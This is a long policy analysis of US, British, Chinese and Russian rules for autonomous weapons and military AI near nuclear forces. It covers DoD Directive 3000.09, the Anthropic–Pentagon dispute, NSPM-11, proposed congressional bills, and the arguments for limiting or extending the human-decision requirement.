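Most autonomous weapons need approval twice, each time from three senior officials. The under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve the weapon before formal development. Before it enters service, the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the under secretary for research and engineering on the panel. The reviewers check, among other things, that lawyers have examined the weapon, that its design accounts for risks to things it is not meant to hit, and that someone will monitor it for changes that could make it fail.

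Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from this review because a person selects their targets. Also exempt are supervised autonomous weapons that protect bases and crewed vessels against sudden or massed attack, and those that protect unmanned craft, as long as they fire at equipment and an operator can stop them. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review in cases of "urgent military need". The U.S. Congress' *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061* covers notification of these waivers.

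Outsiders cannot tell how strict the reviewers are. A Pentagon spokesperson declined to discuss the process for any particular weapon, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023). Reviewers may already have turned down or restricted a system because of what it might do near nuclear forces.

### The undersea vehicle under the directive

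How the directive treats the undersea vehicle depends on what it does with its weapon, if it has one.

| What the vehicle does | Category | Senior review? |
|---|---|---|
| Follows a missile submarine but carries no weapon | Outside the directive | No |
| Fires at one submarine that an operator has selected | Semi-autonomous | No |
| Fires at any submarine it classifies as a hostile hunter | Autonomous | Yes, twice |
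| Fires at incoming torpedoes while an operator can stop it | Supervised, defensive | No |

The directive's exclusion of unarmed platforms, in the first row, is the most troubling for nuclear stability. It makes sense in a policy about the use of force, but a fleet of unarmed vehicles that could follow all of an opponent's missile submarines would threaten the opponent's second-strike force more than a single armed vehicle would.

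In the second row, the vehicle is exempt from review because a person selected the target. But that person may have chosen a contact that the software had labelled a hunter submarine, with no independent way to check the label. In the last row, an operator who has lost contact with a submerged vehicle cannot stop it, so a vehicle that must defend itself out of contact would probably need the full review.

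The third row comes closest to an extra check for nuclear-linked targets. Combatant commanders must use a weapon consistently with the officials' approval, and a modified version needs a new review if its intended targets or operating environment differ enough to fall outside that approval. If the officials approved the vehicle for use against hunter submarines in open ocean, a new version meant for missile submarines near their home ports would probably have to go back to them. But this review requirement applies only to modified versions, so if the original approval covered all submarines everywhere, nobody would have to return to the officials before sending the original vehicle to those ports.

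The directive therefore does not require extra human approval when a target or patrol area is linked to nuclear forces. Such a requirement may exist elsewhere. US commanders keep restricted target lists, and nobody may exceed the limits on a listed target without approval from the headquarters that set them. A missile submarine could well be on such a list, and orders for a particular operation could keep unmanned vehicles out of certain waters. These lists and orders would normally be secret.

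### "Any lawful use" and the dispute with Anthropic

The Pentagon began to loosen its wider AI policy on 9 January 2026, when Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that companies selling AI models to the department must accept "any lawful use" of them, according to Liang. This gives the Pentagon wide freedom to use the models in weapons, because the department's directive on autonomous weapons allows fully autonomous ones once senior officials approve them, and the Pentagon can rewrite that directive without Congress.

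Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, refused contract changes that would have removed its safeguards against their use in fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in February that current models were not reliable enough to run such weapons, though he accepted that the country might one day need them for its defence. Pentagon officials answered that they did not want weapons that operate without human involvement, but objected to a supplier having a say in how the armed forces used a lawful tool. In February and March the Pentagon took what Liang calls "unprecedented coercive actions" against the company, including labelling it a supply-chain risk.

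Anthropic and the Pentagon disagreed less about current practice on weapons than about who could change it. Under the directive, three officials can approve a fully autonomous weapon, and the deputy secretary can waive the need for their approval. A contract clause would have set a limit that no official could lift alone. Anthropic wanted the clause for that reason, while the Pentagon objected that it gave a private company a veto over military operations. Both positions have merit. A company knows its model's weaknesses better than a general does, but voters cannot remove its executives, and a dispute over contract terms during a war could lead to deaths.

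In the June presidential memorandum, NSPM-11, the White House sided with the Pentagon. It ordered agencies to ensure, through contracts or otherwise, that no company can block the use of an AI system that US forces depend on, or materially modify it without the government's approval. Agencies must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policy, although agencies can grant exceptions of up to a year. A supplier would now have trouble insisting that a person approve every attack near nuclear forces. Anthropic had not asked for that, since its weapons condition was about how much a machine did by itself, whatever the target.

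### The April targeting doctrine

In April 2026 the Pentagon approved a new edition of its joint targeting doctrine, the procedures the US armed forces use to decide what to attack. The document is unclassified, but the department has not published it, and the newest public edition dates from 2018. Reporters who reviewed the new edition described it in Bloomberg's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*.

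A new chapter on the future of targeting predicts a move from systems "in which a human initiates actions" to ones "where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", or, in the usual terms, from a human in the loop to a human on the loop. It says the speed of future warfare and rivals' progress in AI "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". It also acknowledges "serious moral and legal dilemmas" and a need for clear ethical guidelines, but the document does not provide them.

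Bloomberg describes the chapter as a forecast. It changes the expected norm but does not authorize any weapon to fire, and the directive already allowed weapons with a human on the loop. Officers who write requirements for the next generation of drones read doctrine to learn what the force will want, and they can now cite a chapter in which AI acts first.

A Pentagon official responded that the department "ensures that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that its AI does not autonomously select or strike targets. This is stricter than the directive, which requires neither, but it is only a statement to a reporter. Its scope also depends on what counts as "critical", as did that of the Biden administration's nuclear promise. If classifying a submarine is not a critical decision, software could do it without a human in the loop.

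The same day, the Pentagon announced that it would field a network of AI agents for battle management and targeting. Cameron Stanley, its chief digital and AI officer, said that human judgment would stay "at the center of every targeting decision". Such systems may affect nuclear-adjacent operations more than the drones do, because they suggest which targets a commander sees first. A target list compiled quickly might include a radar that watches for both aircraft and nuclear missiles. The reported parts of the doctrine don't require anyone to flag that radar for a higher-ranking officer.

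### The new directive that has not appeared

NSPM-11 ordered a rewrite of Directive 3000.09 by 3 September 2026 and a review every year after that. Under the new text, AI systems that the Pentagon adopts must "respect the chain of command and operational authorities". In early September, the Washington Examiner's *Trump's AI mandate* noted that the deadline was about to pass. The Pentagon had not published a new directive by early December. It may have missed the deadline, or issued the text without publishing it, as it did with the targeting doctrine.

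The memorandum gives only a rough idea of what the new directive will contain. It never uses the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment", but it does require "controllability", which it defines as the ability to monitor a system and "take corrective action as needed". A person on the loop would satisfy this requirement. A staff officer who reads a log the next morning and reprograms the vehicle might also satisfy it, since the definition sets no time limit for the correction. The new directive could be stricter, and it could keep the old phrase.

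A week after the memorandum, Senator Gallego (2026), a Democrat, wrote to Hegseth about the risks of a hurried revision. He asked how the Pentagon would offset those risks if the new text sped up fielding, shortened testing or reduced commanders' ability to exercise judgment.

Other critics have proposed changes to the definitions. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* argues for tightening the existing categories and doubts that they distinguish finely enough between different kinds of target groups. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, proposes a larger change, which is to treat the software that combines sensor data and selects targets as a weapon system in its own right. The 2023 text of the policy covers only weapons, so a program that produces target lists for people to approve can avoid the review that a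 drone must pass. The CSIS change would make such programs subject to review, although their reviewers would still have no instruction to ask about nuclear forces.

The *Washington Examiner* opinion piece argues that the Pentagon should build human control into the machines instead of relying on definitions. Kennedy's coded locks did something similar for nuclear weapons. Nobody has ordered an equivalent for conventional drones, such as a geographic lock that keeps a vehicle's torpedo disarmed near an opponent's submarine bases until a higher headquarters sends a code. Such a lock would be fairly simple to use in the air, but the code might not reach a vehicle underwater.

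Even a good directive depends on people to apply it, and the Pentagon has few of them. In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, published a survey of officials in charge of ten Pentagon AI projects. Some of these projects identify targets, and others process surveillance or support tactical decisions. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), four of the ten officials said their project's requirements did not align with the department's principles for responsible AI, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system continuously once it was in use. The office that teaches those principles had filled three of its ten posts. The sample is small, at ten of more than 300 projects, and some were at an early stage. But the Pentagon would rely on monitoring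 to learn that a classifier had begun to confuse one kind of submarine with another.

### The Autonomous Warfare Command

On 30 September 2026 Hegseth announced a new headquarters for unmanned forces, the US Autonomous Warfare Command. It would be the military's twelfth combatant command (Peniston, 2026, *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’*). Combatant commands run US military operations, either in a region such as the Indo-Pacific or for a function such as nuclear deterrence, which is STRATCOM's responsibility.

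The new command's approved mission is mostly about supply, despite its name. It will work with industry to "rapidly build and sustain scalable, cost-effective unmanned capabilities", according to a 30 November memo obtained by Vincent (2026) for *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*. The memo sets 7 January 2027 as the deadline for sending President Trump a choice of commander and 1 October 2027 for an initial operating capability. The Pentagon also wants the command to have "service-like authorities", meaning some of the powers over money, equipment and training that normally belong to the Army, Navy and Air Force.

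In June the Pentagon left the services in charge of the largest unmanned aircraft programmes, including the Air Force's drone fighters and the Navy's long-range MQ-4C patrol aircraft. The new command leaves that arrangement in place for now, according to Newsinfo's *В США затеяли перестройку военных сил*, a Russian account. It cites Mark Cancian, an analyst at the institute that produced *Defining Autonomy*, who expects the command's powers to be hard to define because "drone" covers everything from a $500 quadcopter to a $150 million MQ-4C. A patrol aircraft that searches for submarines matters far more to an opponent's nuclear forces than a quadcopter does, so dividing the programmes this way could affect who thinks about nuclear risk.

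The command also needs a law. The Senate's draft defence act would create a similar body, the Robotic and Autonomous Systems Command, and make it responsible for training, doctrine and "operational employment through other combatant commands", in the wording Liang quotes. A congressional staffer described its buying powers as "limited" in Breaking Defense's *SASC's $1.14T defense policy bill creates combatant command for drones* (2026). In December, Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous* reported doubtful support in Congress. Under the November memo, the defense secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary" if no legislation comes.

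Under the Senate's wording, an admiral in the Pacific would still command the undersea vehicle on its patrol, and the new headquarters would have supplied it, trained its operators and written the doctrine for its use. That doctrine would be a natural place for a rule about operating near nuclear forces. Neither the approved mission nor the memo's milestones include such a rule or cover who approves targets.

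### The Senate and House versions

The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft of the fiscal 2027 defence act would write detailed rules for autonomous weapons into law for the first time. The same package would ban AI decisions to launch nuclear weapons. Under the draft, the Pentagon would have to "maximize uses" of autonomy and AI, and designs would have to let commanders and operators exercise "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force". Weapons would need a means of human intervention and a fail-safe for manual control. They would also have to record the data and logic behind each choice of target, and the Pentagon would collect reports of failures and near misses in one place.

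A government that had sunk a missile submarine by mistake could use the records and reports to work out what happened and perhaps to convince the other side that it was a mistake. They would not slow the vehicle down beforehand. The committee also gave much of the testing to an office whose budget the Pentagon has proposed to cut by two-thirds, as Liang points out.

Most of this language comes from the U.S. Senate's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026* (2026), a bill by two Democratic senators, Chris Coons and Jack Reed. It tries to define "appropriate levels of human judgment" by sorting weapons into two levels. Level 1 weapons would pose little or no risk to human life if they failed to act as designed, and Level 2 weapons would pose a moderate to high risk. An armed undersea vehicle would clearly be at Level 2, but so would a small drone with a grenade. The bill has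 no higher level for weapons that could start a nuclear crisis. Its test again concerns failure, so it does not cover a weapon that alarms a nuclear power by working as designed.

The bill also has an exception that suits underwater vehicles fairly well. A weapon that no human continuously monitors can be exempt from the bill's requirements if the secretary of defense finds, after a review, that it is safer and more reliable for its task than supervised alternatives. The secretary must notify the congressional defence committees, any of which can object within 30 days. This would give people outside the Pentagon a real check, and a committee could object because a weapon was meant to hunt near missile submarines. But the committees would be judging a type of weapon and its intended use, perhaps years before a particular patrol. The committee's draft follows the Coons-Reed bill closely but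 not completely, so the exception may differ in the final text.

The House version is shorter. It requires the Pentagon to update its directive and consider many of the same issues, but lets the department decide most of them. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Senate NDAA draft strengthens human oversight of autonomous weapons*, a statement from an advocacy group, criticises the House for not strengthening the requirements for human control. The House approach would be easier to adapt as the technology changes, but it would also let the administration write the rules that are supposed to restrain it.

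Three House members from both parties proposed a separate, stricter bill in July. It would put every intentionally lethal use of an autonomous or AI-enabled weapon under "human oversight, approval, or a human-in-the-loop", according to Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026). Because of the "or", having a person watch could be enough. A stronger clause would require commanders to check AI-generated targets against a non-AI source for the first five years. In the undersea example, someone might have to listen to the recording or compare the contact with intelligence on where the opponent's submarines are. This is the proposal most likely to catch a misclassified missile submarine, and it would apply equally to targets with no nuclear role, such as a truck.

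House and Senate committee staff were negotiating a single defence bill from their two versions in mid-November, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026). Both versions expire if Congress does not pass a bill by 3 January 2027. Reed's framework would probably return in that case, because the Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November and he is in line to lead the Senate committee.

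### British, Chinese and Russian policy

Other governments have published less detail than the United States. British policy, set out in a paper that accompanied the defence AI strategy of June 2022, requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. The phrase resembles the American one and is about as vague. "Context" could include the presence of a nuclear-armed submarine, but the paper leaves the defence ministry to decide what human involvement each context requires.

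China has taken a different approach at the UN talks on autonomous weapons in Geneva, where some states want a ban. Its 2022 paper separated acceptable autonomous weapons from unacceptable ones, which it defined by five features: they are lethal, they operate with no human control at any point, nobody can stop them once they have started, they kill indiscriminately, and they learn and change on their own beyond what people expect. If a weapon must have all five to be unacceptable, hardly any real system would be, and China could sign a ban on such weapons without giving up anything it is likely to build. An undersea vehicle that its crew could recall would be acceptable under this definition wherever it patrolled. A vehicle that lost radio contact for a few hours would have at least one of the five features during that time. The 2025 white paper's line about keeping "all relevant weapons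 systems" under human control is broader, but it gives no test that a naval officer could apply.

In its papers for the Geneva talks, Russia accepts that people should control autonomous weapons and holds that each state should choose its own form of control. It opposes a new treaty on the subject. A Russian commander may be under strict orders about unmanned vehicles near American submarines, but the published policy leaves Moscow free to issue such orders, change them or have none.

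## The case for limiting the human requirement to nuclear use

Many American officials and advisers support a strict rule for nuclear use and loose rules for almost everything else. The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence gave the fullest statement of this view in its 2021 chapter *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Risks Associated with AI-Enabled Warfare*. The commission, whose proposal led to the American nuclear promise, wanted only humans to authorise nuclear use. In the same chapter, it opposed a global ban on autonomous weapons, judged that the Pentagon's procedures could make such weapons safe and lawful, and, in a footnote, recommended AI for nuclear early warning.

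### A rare decision that is easy to recognise

No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. On ChinaTalk, Chris McGuire, who worked for the commission, argues that a human must decide whether to use one again because nobody can predict what would follow. He sees little downside to keeping a human in that role. The president would have a very stressful few minutes, but the United States has planned for that and even for the president's death. McGuire argues that removing the human would add a lot of risk for a small military gain.

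Pranay Vaddi, a former White House arms control official, adds that the choice is political. Software can estimate which targets a strike would destroy, but a president must also judge whether the enemy's people would fight on and how Americans would react. If the choice were only a calculation, he says, the United States could have fed its war plan into a computer long ago.

A nuclear order is also easy to recognise, since only one person can lawfully give it and it takes the form of a coded message. Few other military decisions are so clearly defined. McGuire looked for other bright lines while at the commission and the White House, but found none because automation was spreading through every kind of weapon. For now, he would probably accept only one addition, a ban on fully autonomous nuclear delivery systems.

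McGuire's rule is narrower in one respect than the official American promise, which covers ending nuclear use as well as starting it. He expects that once nuclear weapons are in use, leaders will delegate many decisions to AI, perhaps including some about further nuclear strikes. Rarity is a good reason to single out the first nuclear order, but a tenth could kill as many people, so the argument from the gravity of nuclear use supports requiring a human decision for later orders too.

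### Fast attacks and lost links

In conventional combat, waiting for a person to decide can mean losing. SecurityWeek reported that Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, gave an example on a podcast in March 2026: the United States has 90 seconds to respond to a Chinese hypersonic missile, and a human operator may be unable to tell by eye what to shoot at. Michael considers an autonomous response low-risk because it would happen in space, against an attacking missile. He said the military was writing procedures that would vary the level of autonomy with the risk.

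Some campaigners for tighter control accept part of this argument. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) proposes a law that would give a person at least five seconds to decide before an autonomous weapon attacks people. The law would exempt time-critical defensive systems and let commanders waive the rule.

Jamming makes the problem worse, because an enemy with a transmitter can disable a drone that needs permission by radio for each attack. In August 2026, Admiral Richard Correll, who now leads STRATCOM, named the jamming of communications and sensors as a main threat, according to GovCIO Media & Research's *Stratcom Commander*. Seawater cuts the link to underwater drones even without jamming. The commission called a requirement for human approval of every step in an attack "neither realistic nor desirable". It warned that commanders might turn instead to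 unguided weapons, which are less precise and could do more unintended damage.

Jordan Schneider, who hosts ChinaTalk, doubts that legal limits would last a week into a war once an army could release a thousand drones at the press of a button. But in his example, a fleet finds and destroys all of a country's ballistic missile launchers. If that country has nuclear weapons, some of those launchers may carry them, so the attack that provides the military benefit is also the kind most likely to alarm the country's leaders.

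### Delegating without giving up responsibility

Commanders have always delegated the details of an attack. A general who orders an artillery barrage doesn't choose where each shell lands, but is still responsible for it. The commission applies the same reasoning to software. Once a person has authorised an attack on a target or group of targets, the weapon can complete the remaining steps by itself and the person stays accountable.

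Where feasible and necessary, the commission wants designers to build in points at which the weapon must stop until a person has reviewed its status and approved the next stage. The number of these points depends on how predictable the weapon is, what might go wrong, how large the threat is and how much time there is. For example, the commission says a weapon operating for a long time in a city may need more frequent approval than one underwater or in space, where conditions are more predictable and there are fewer people.

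The commission's example gives unmanned systems more freedom underwater and in space than in cities. That makes sense for protecting civilians, but for nuclear risk the order is nearly the reverse, because missile submarines hide underwater and missile-warning satellites are in space. The commission's method could take this into account, since it considers possible outcomes. But a navy that followed the example would give an unmanned vehicle near a missile submarine more freedom than a drone above a city street.

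### A promise that rivals can make

A wider rule would be hard to negotiate and harder to verify. The commission noted that governments had discussed autonomous weapons at the UN since 2014 without agreeing on a definition. To verify a ban, foreign inspectors would need short-notice access to the code inside weapons, which states were unlikely to allow. The commission expected any Russian or Chinese commitment to be empty, so a ban would mostly restrain the United States and its allies.

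Nobody can verify a promise about nuclear use either, but it asks governments to give up much less. The commission thought it could still be stabilising, as a response to "a classic prisoner's dilemma". But the commission also assumed that a government would have less reason to automate its nuclear launches if it believed its rivals had not done so, which probably makes the situation an assurance game instead. In an assurance game, each side's choice depends on what it expects of the other, so even a promise that nobody can check can help. Such a promise would be worthless in a prisoner's dilemma, where each side does better by cheating whatever the other does.

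The assumption may not hold for Russia. McGuire thinks Russia has an automated system because its leaders don't trust their own people to carry out a launch order, and American restraint would not change that distrust. The commission conceded in a footnote that a political agreement was unlikely to help with this kind of motive.

Some supporters see the narrow promise mainly as a starting point. Jacob Stokes and Daniel Remler of CNAS, a Washington research institute, suggested in *Trump Should Talk to Xi About Military AI* (2026) that the two presidents reaffirm the nuclear commitment and have experts work out how to implement it. The talks could then move on to conventional weapons, and to cases such as a collision between two countries' autonomous drone ships. They wanted to do this without "unrealistic constraints" on military technology.

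### What Strategic Command wants from AI

STRATCOM's leaders argue that AI can improve nuclear decisions without making them. In August 2024 General Anthony Cotton, then its commander, told reporters that US policy barred AI from authorising nuclear operations but that it could help people analyse large amounts of intelligence (The Washington Times, 2024). That October he told an intelligence conference that AI "will enhance our decision-making capabilities" but must never make the decisions (Air & Space Forces Magazine, *AI ‘Will Enhance’ Nuclear Command and Control, Says STRATCOM Boss*). 404 Media's *Why the US General in Charge of Nuclear Weapons* criticised the speech, complaining that the military was using buzzwords without explaining what it planned to do.

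Cotton was more specific on 19 November, in a public interview published as CSIS's *Sea, Land, Air, and NC3* (2024). He said his staff were losing terabytes of data they had no time to process. He wanted AI to help them sort surveillance material, track the state of their forces and make plans. If a president asked for something new, Cotton would have to ask for a couple of hours, and he wanted to be able to return with options in a couple of minutes. He said STRATCOM would never have a computer that controls nuclear missiles, like the one in the film *WarGames*. He had also issued a document telling his command what it could and could not do with AI.

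Correll took a similar position in August 2026. According to GovCIO Media & Research, he said that AI could flag signs of change long before a human analyst would spot them and could quickly model missions in support of leaders' aims, but that it would not replace humans for key decisions. He acknowledged that the United States was "not where we need to be yet" in putting new technology to use.

AI could reduce early-warning errors by comparing sensors. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a radar and an infrared satellite each give a false alarm in one check out of 100. If their errors are independent, both will give a false alarm together in only one check out of 10,000. Officers already make this comparison, and the commission wanted AI to help with it. Vaddi thinks faster detection might give a president more time to choose between striking back immediately and waiting out the attack.

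But the president may not get the time saved. If planners can produce options in two minutes, advisers and rivals may come to expect a decision in five. Cotton described how quickly his staff could answer, but not how long a president would have to think.

### Lin's test for individual uses

In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (Texas National Security Review, 2025), Stanford researcher Herbert Lin gives six conditions that each make a use of AI short of the launch decision less risky. Most serious proposals fall between two extremes, letting AI decide to launch, which he considers absurd, and letting it complete words in a report about missiles, which he considers harmless. His example of a low-risk use is predictive maintenance. The other two columns of the table apply his conditions to harder cases.

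| Condition | Predicting when a missile part will fail | Assessing a missile warning | Identifying a submarine before an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistakes do little harm | Yes | No | No |
| Companies do similar work | Yes | Only in part | Only in part |
| People have time to check the result | Yes | Minutes at most | Depends on the orders and the radio link |
| The result can be tested against known facts | Yes | Rarely | Rarely |
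| The rest of the system works without the AI | Yes | If officers keep their own sensor displays | Not if the vehicle is out of contact |
| Someone can limit the damage from a failure | Yes | Until the president orders a launch | Not once the torpedo hits |

The more of Lin's conditions a use of AI meets, the better the case for it, but Lin does not combine them into a score because they measure different things. The case also depends on a country's weapons. A state with missiles in silos may feel pressure to launch before an attack destroys them, so false warnings are more dangerous for it than for a state whose missiles are all at sea. Some uses would strengthen human control. AI could continuously screen people with access to nuclear weapons for signs of trouble, or recognise them at the door by the way they walk.

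The article only partly supports wide freedom to use AI in decisions short of a nuclear launch. Lin thinks countries should mostly restrain themselves, because nobody could verify an agreement to limit military AI. But he thinks their existing promises don't go far enough, since they leave the human's role undefined. Under his conditions, classifying a submarine just before an attack is about as risky as assessing a missile warning, although only the missile warning is part of nuclear command.

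### Where supporters disagree, and what they assume

Supporters of a narrow rule disagree about whether to use AI inside the nuclear system. McGuire, the commission and STRATCOM's leaders want it used for warning, planning or both. Others would give it wide freedom in conventional operations but keep it away from anything nuclear. When the commission published its interim report in 2019, Breaking Defense noted that some commanders were publicly reluctant to trust AI, especially for anything related to nuclear weapons.

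Nuclear applications of AI rely on simulated data, as former US official Michael Horowitz discussed on the podcast Horns of a Dilemma (2026). Simulated data caused a false alarm in November 1979, when a training tape somehow ended up in a live American warning computer. Lin argues that an AI combining all the sensor data would almost certainly have taken this for a real attack, because a realistic tape imitates every sensor. Radar and infrared would both have been wrong for the same reason, so comparing them would not have helped, and someone had to look beyond the sensors.

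Those who want AI only in conventional operations must assume that states can keep those operations from forcing nuclear choices. Anyone who also wants it in nuclear warning and planning must assume that a leader can judge information AI has prepared. Both assumptions are about how people and machines behave in a crisis, so states cannot make them true by making a promise.

Some supporters give reasons to doubt the first premise. Cotton said in 2024 that superior AI allows "more effective integration of conventional and nuclear capabilities" (*New STRATCOM Boss Stresses Deterrence in 'Tech-Saturated' World*, Air & Space Forces Magazine, 2025). On ChinaTalk, Vaddi described a mobile missile launcher hidden in a forest, which might take two or three nuclear weapons to destroy if the intelligence were slightly out of date. A conventional drone already circling nearby could destroy it instead,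 and the United States might then need fewer nuclear weapons. But the launcher's owner would lose part of its nuclear force to a conventional drone. McGuire is "profoundly worried" that AI will make it possible to find missile submarines.

### Does a narrow rule permit everything else?

Horowitz, in ChinaTalk's *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth*, has a good answer to critics who object that a rule against one act implies permission for all the others. American law and treaties already require human responsibility for the use of force, whether the weapon is a bow and arrow, a radar-guided missile or an autonomous system. A commander who sends a drone to attack a hospital is as guilty as one who sends a pilot. On this view, the nuclear rule adds an absolute requirement to laws and orders that still apply to everything else. Extending it to "major" operations would give governments more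 to argue about and might weaken the one part they now agree on.

Supporters can also reply that human approval is often the wrong remedy. A missile submarine is no safer when a person steers the vehicle following it. Limiting where unmanned vehicles may patrol would help more than having an officer approve each course change.

The laws Horowitz relies on were mostly written to protect civilians, prisoners and the wounded. In wartime, an enemy's missile submarine is a lawful target. A commander could obey every one of those laws and take full responsibility for sinking the submarine without having to consider how the enemy government would respond to losing part of its nuclear force.

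## The case for human control beyond the decision to use nuclear weapons

Two groups think a rule that covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons is too narrow. Arms control organisations worry that a lawful attack on a submarine, or faulty software in a warning centre, could push a leader towards using nuclear weapons. They want human control over everything that informs a nuclear decision or threatens nuclear forces. Humanitarian organisations such as the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) worry about whom autonomous weapons kill and who is held responsible. They want human control over every such weapon, however little it has to do with nuclear weapons. A bill that Senator Kirsten Gillibrand introduced in June 2026 draws on both positions. In some operations, though, one group's rule would forbid what the other's allows.

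### Separating warning from launch

Daryl Kimball, who directs the Arms Control Association, told a meeting of Nobel laureates in July that the "human in the loop" principle was necessary but "clearly insufficient". He wants governments to add firebreaks, which are technical or procedural barriers that stop an automated process from leading to nuclear use without human approval. His association is preparing a list of possible firebreaks with a Berkeley laboratory and the European Leadership Network, according to the association's *Firebreaks*.

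The most concrete safeguard would be to keep AI used for early warning physically disconnected from the systems used to authorize a launch. A person would have to read the software's conclusion in one system and act on it in another. This is meant to stop a programming error, a hacker or a badly configured connection from turning a false warning into a launch. Kimball thinks the danger from badly configured connections will grow because the Pentagon plans to integrate the command systems of its nuclear and conventional forces. Such integration is a form of entanglement, in which the two kinds of force share bases, carriers, sensors or command links. A fault in software written for conventional operations could then affect nuclear weapons.

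Like Kennedy's coded locks, a physical gap doesn't depend on anyone's good behaviour. It would also require little change from the United States, since people already pass the order down the chain. But an officer who believes a false alarm on one side of the gap can still report it to the other side by telephone. Kimball therefore also wants nuclear states to give up plans for prompt retaliation, which would give a leader more time to question the alarm.

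He also suggests automated "tripwires" that would block any action leading to nuclear use or escalation until a person approved it. A tripwire could work for nuclear use, because a launch order has a fixed form that a machine can recognise. Escalation is harder to recognise because it has no fixed form. For example, a tripwire in an undersea vehicle would have to recognise that the contact ahead was a missile submarine, and the vehicle's classifier may have misidentified it.

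### Keeping AI out of nuclear targeting

In *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, Kimball (2026) would also bar AI from selecting targets for nuclear war plans and from "adaptive" targeting, which means drawing up new nuclear options during a conflict. The danger is that, even if nothing malfunctions, a leader with a few minutes to decide will pick from a list that a program wrote. Kimball fears that such lists would neglect "creative, human-centered solutions", which presumably include waiting or telephoning the other side.

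Of all the restrictions, this one would affect Strategic Command most, because the command would lose much of the speed in preparing new options that General Cotton hoped to gain from AI. The loss may be smaller than it sounds, because the president already has a book of prepared plans for the most urgent case. But those plans may not fit a crisis that nobody foresaw.

Gillibrand's U.S. Senate bill, the *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026*, would write the ban into law. It would prohibit the Pentagon from using AI to select nuclear targets or to carry out the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon, with no waiver. But the bill doesn't define "selection". Planners already use computers to calculate how likely a weapon is to destroy a target, and the bill borrows a statutory definition of AI that covers almost any machine making predictions or recommendations towards a goal people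 have set. Depending on how strictly it is read, the ban might cover an ordinary program that ranks targets, or it might allow software to rank thousands of them as long as an officer ticked the top fifty.

The drafting is also inconsistent. One section forbids using AI for nuclear targeting and launch outright, while another lists both among the uses a senior official can approve. The ban presumably prevails, but a Pentagon lawyer could cite the other section to argue that these uses are allowed with approval.

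The Senate Armed Services Committee left the targeting ban out of its draft defence act. The Office of Senator Kirsten Gillibrand says the draft includes other AI guardrails she proposed, but that she did not vote for it in committee because of its cost and the war with Iran. Her full bill, S. 4656, went to committee the day she introduced it, according to the U.S. Congress text.

### Testing AI before it enters nuclear command

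The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons* would allow AI in nuclear command after testing that matches the risk. The American nuclear command, control and communications system has more than 200 components, and some already use simple AI. A tool that assesses warnings or advises a commander deserves much stricter treatment than a model of how warheads age, which could leak secrets but is unlikely to start a war.

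The memo proposes three kinds of test. Evaluators would measure how often a model confidently produces false information, using data like those it would meet in use, since a good score on public data may mean little. They would test for automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence should raise doubt, by watching people use the tool when tired, distracted or under pressure. This bias can reduce a person in the loop to an onlooker. Finally, they would attack the system themselves, for example by corrupting its training data or feeding it inputs designed to mislead it.

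Strategic Command would help write the tests and then run them with the Pentagon's chief AI office. It knows best how its people would use the tools, but it would be evaluating products that its own commanders requested. The independent audits Kimball calls for would help address this conflict of interest. The memo also sets no failing score, and nobody has data from a real nuclear attack to test against. The tests are therefore more useful for finding bad tools than for proving that a tool is safe. They would also miss the ordinary intelligence software outside the nuclear system that worries Shanahan.

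Gillibrand's bill would make similar checks compulsory for "high-consequence" AI. An under secretary or the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs would have to determine in writing that the Pentagon had tested the system realistically, recorded how it can fail and prepared a fallback. Congress would be notified 15 days before the first deployment, or within 48 hours afterwards in extraordinary circumstances. *Gillibrand Introduces Groundbreaking New Bill* (2026), from the Office of Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, includes nuclear command among the covered uses, but the bill's list of compulsory categories names only nuclear targeting and launch. The defense secretary might therefore be able to exclude warning software from the requirements.

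In Responsible Statecraft's *Lawmakers pump brakes on military AI*, Roberto González, an anthropologist who studies military technology, asks what such a law would achieve if Emil Michael, an under secretary who strongly advocates military AI, could sign the approvals. Xiaodon Liang of the Arms Control Association replies that the Pentagon should have to justify new AI tools in nuclear matters. González is probably right that a willing official would sign, but the signature would still identify someone to question when a tool failed.

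Getto (2026), in *The Charge of the Silicon Brigade*, would avoid these difficulties by keeping AI entirely out of nuclear command. His rule is easier to state than a testing programme, but the Space Force would have to remove the AI it has already accepted in its missile-warning software and give up the extra warning time that Vaddi and the Federation of American Scientists think AI could provide.

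### Limits near another country's nuclear forces

Arms control groups have said least about autonomous operations around nuclear forces and infrastructure, which may matter most. Kimball shares Shanahan's worry about AI that can track nuclear forces, and extends it to autonomous weapons that loiter near them. A government under that threat might strike first in a crisis or build more weapons. He also lists autonomous attacks on nuclear-related infrastructure among the risks. But he does not propose an exclusion zone or say who should authorize an approach to another country's missile submarine.

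Gillibrand's bill does not define a zone either. It addresses escalation directly only where it requires the Pentagon to describe the safeguards against "flash wars, or unintended escalation" when asking Congress to approve an otherwise forbidden autonomous weapon.

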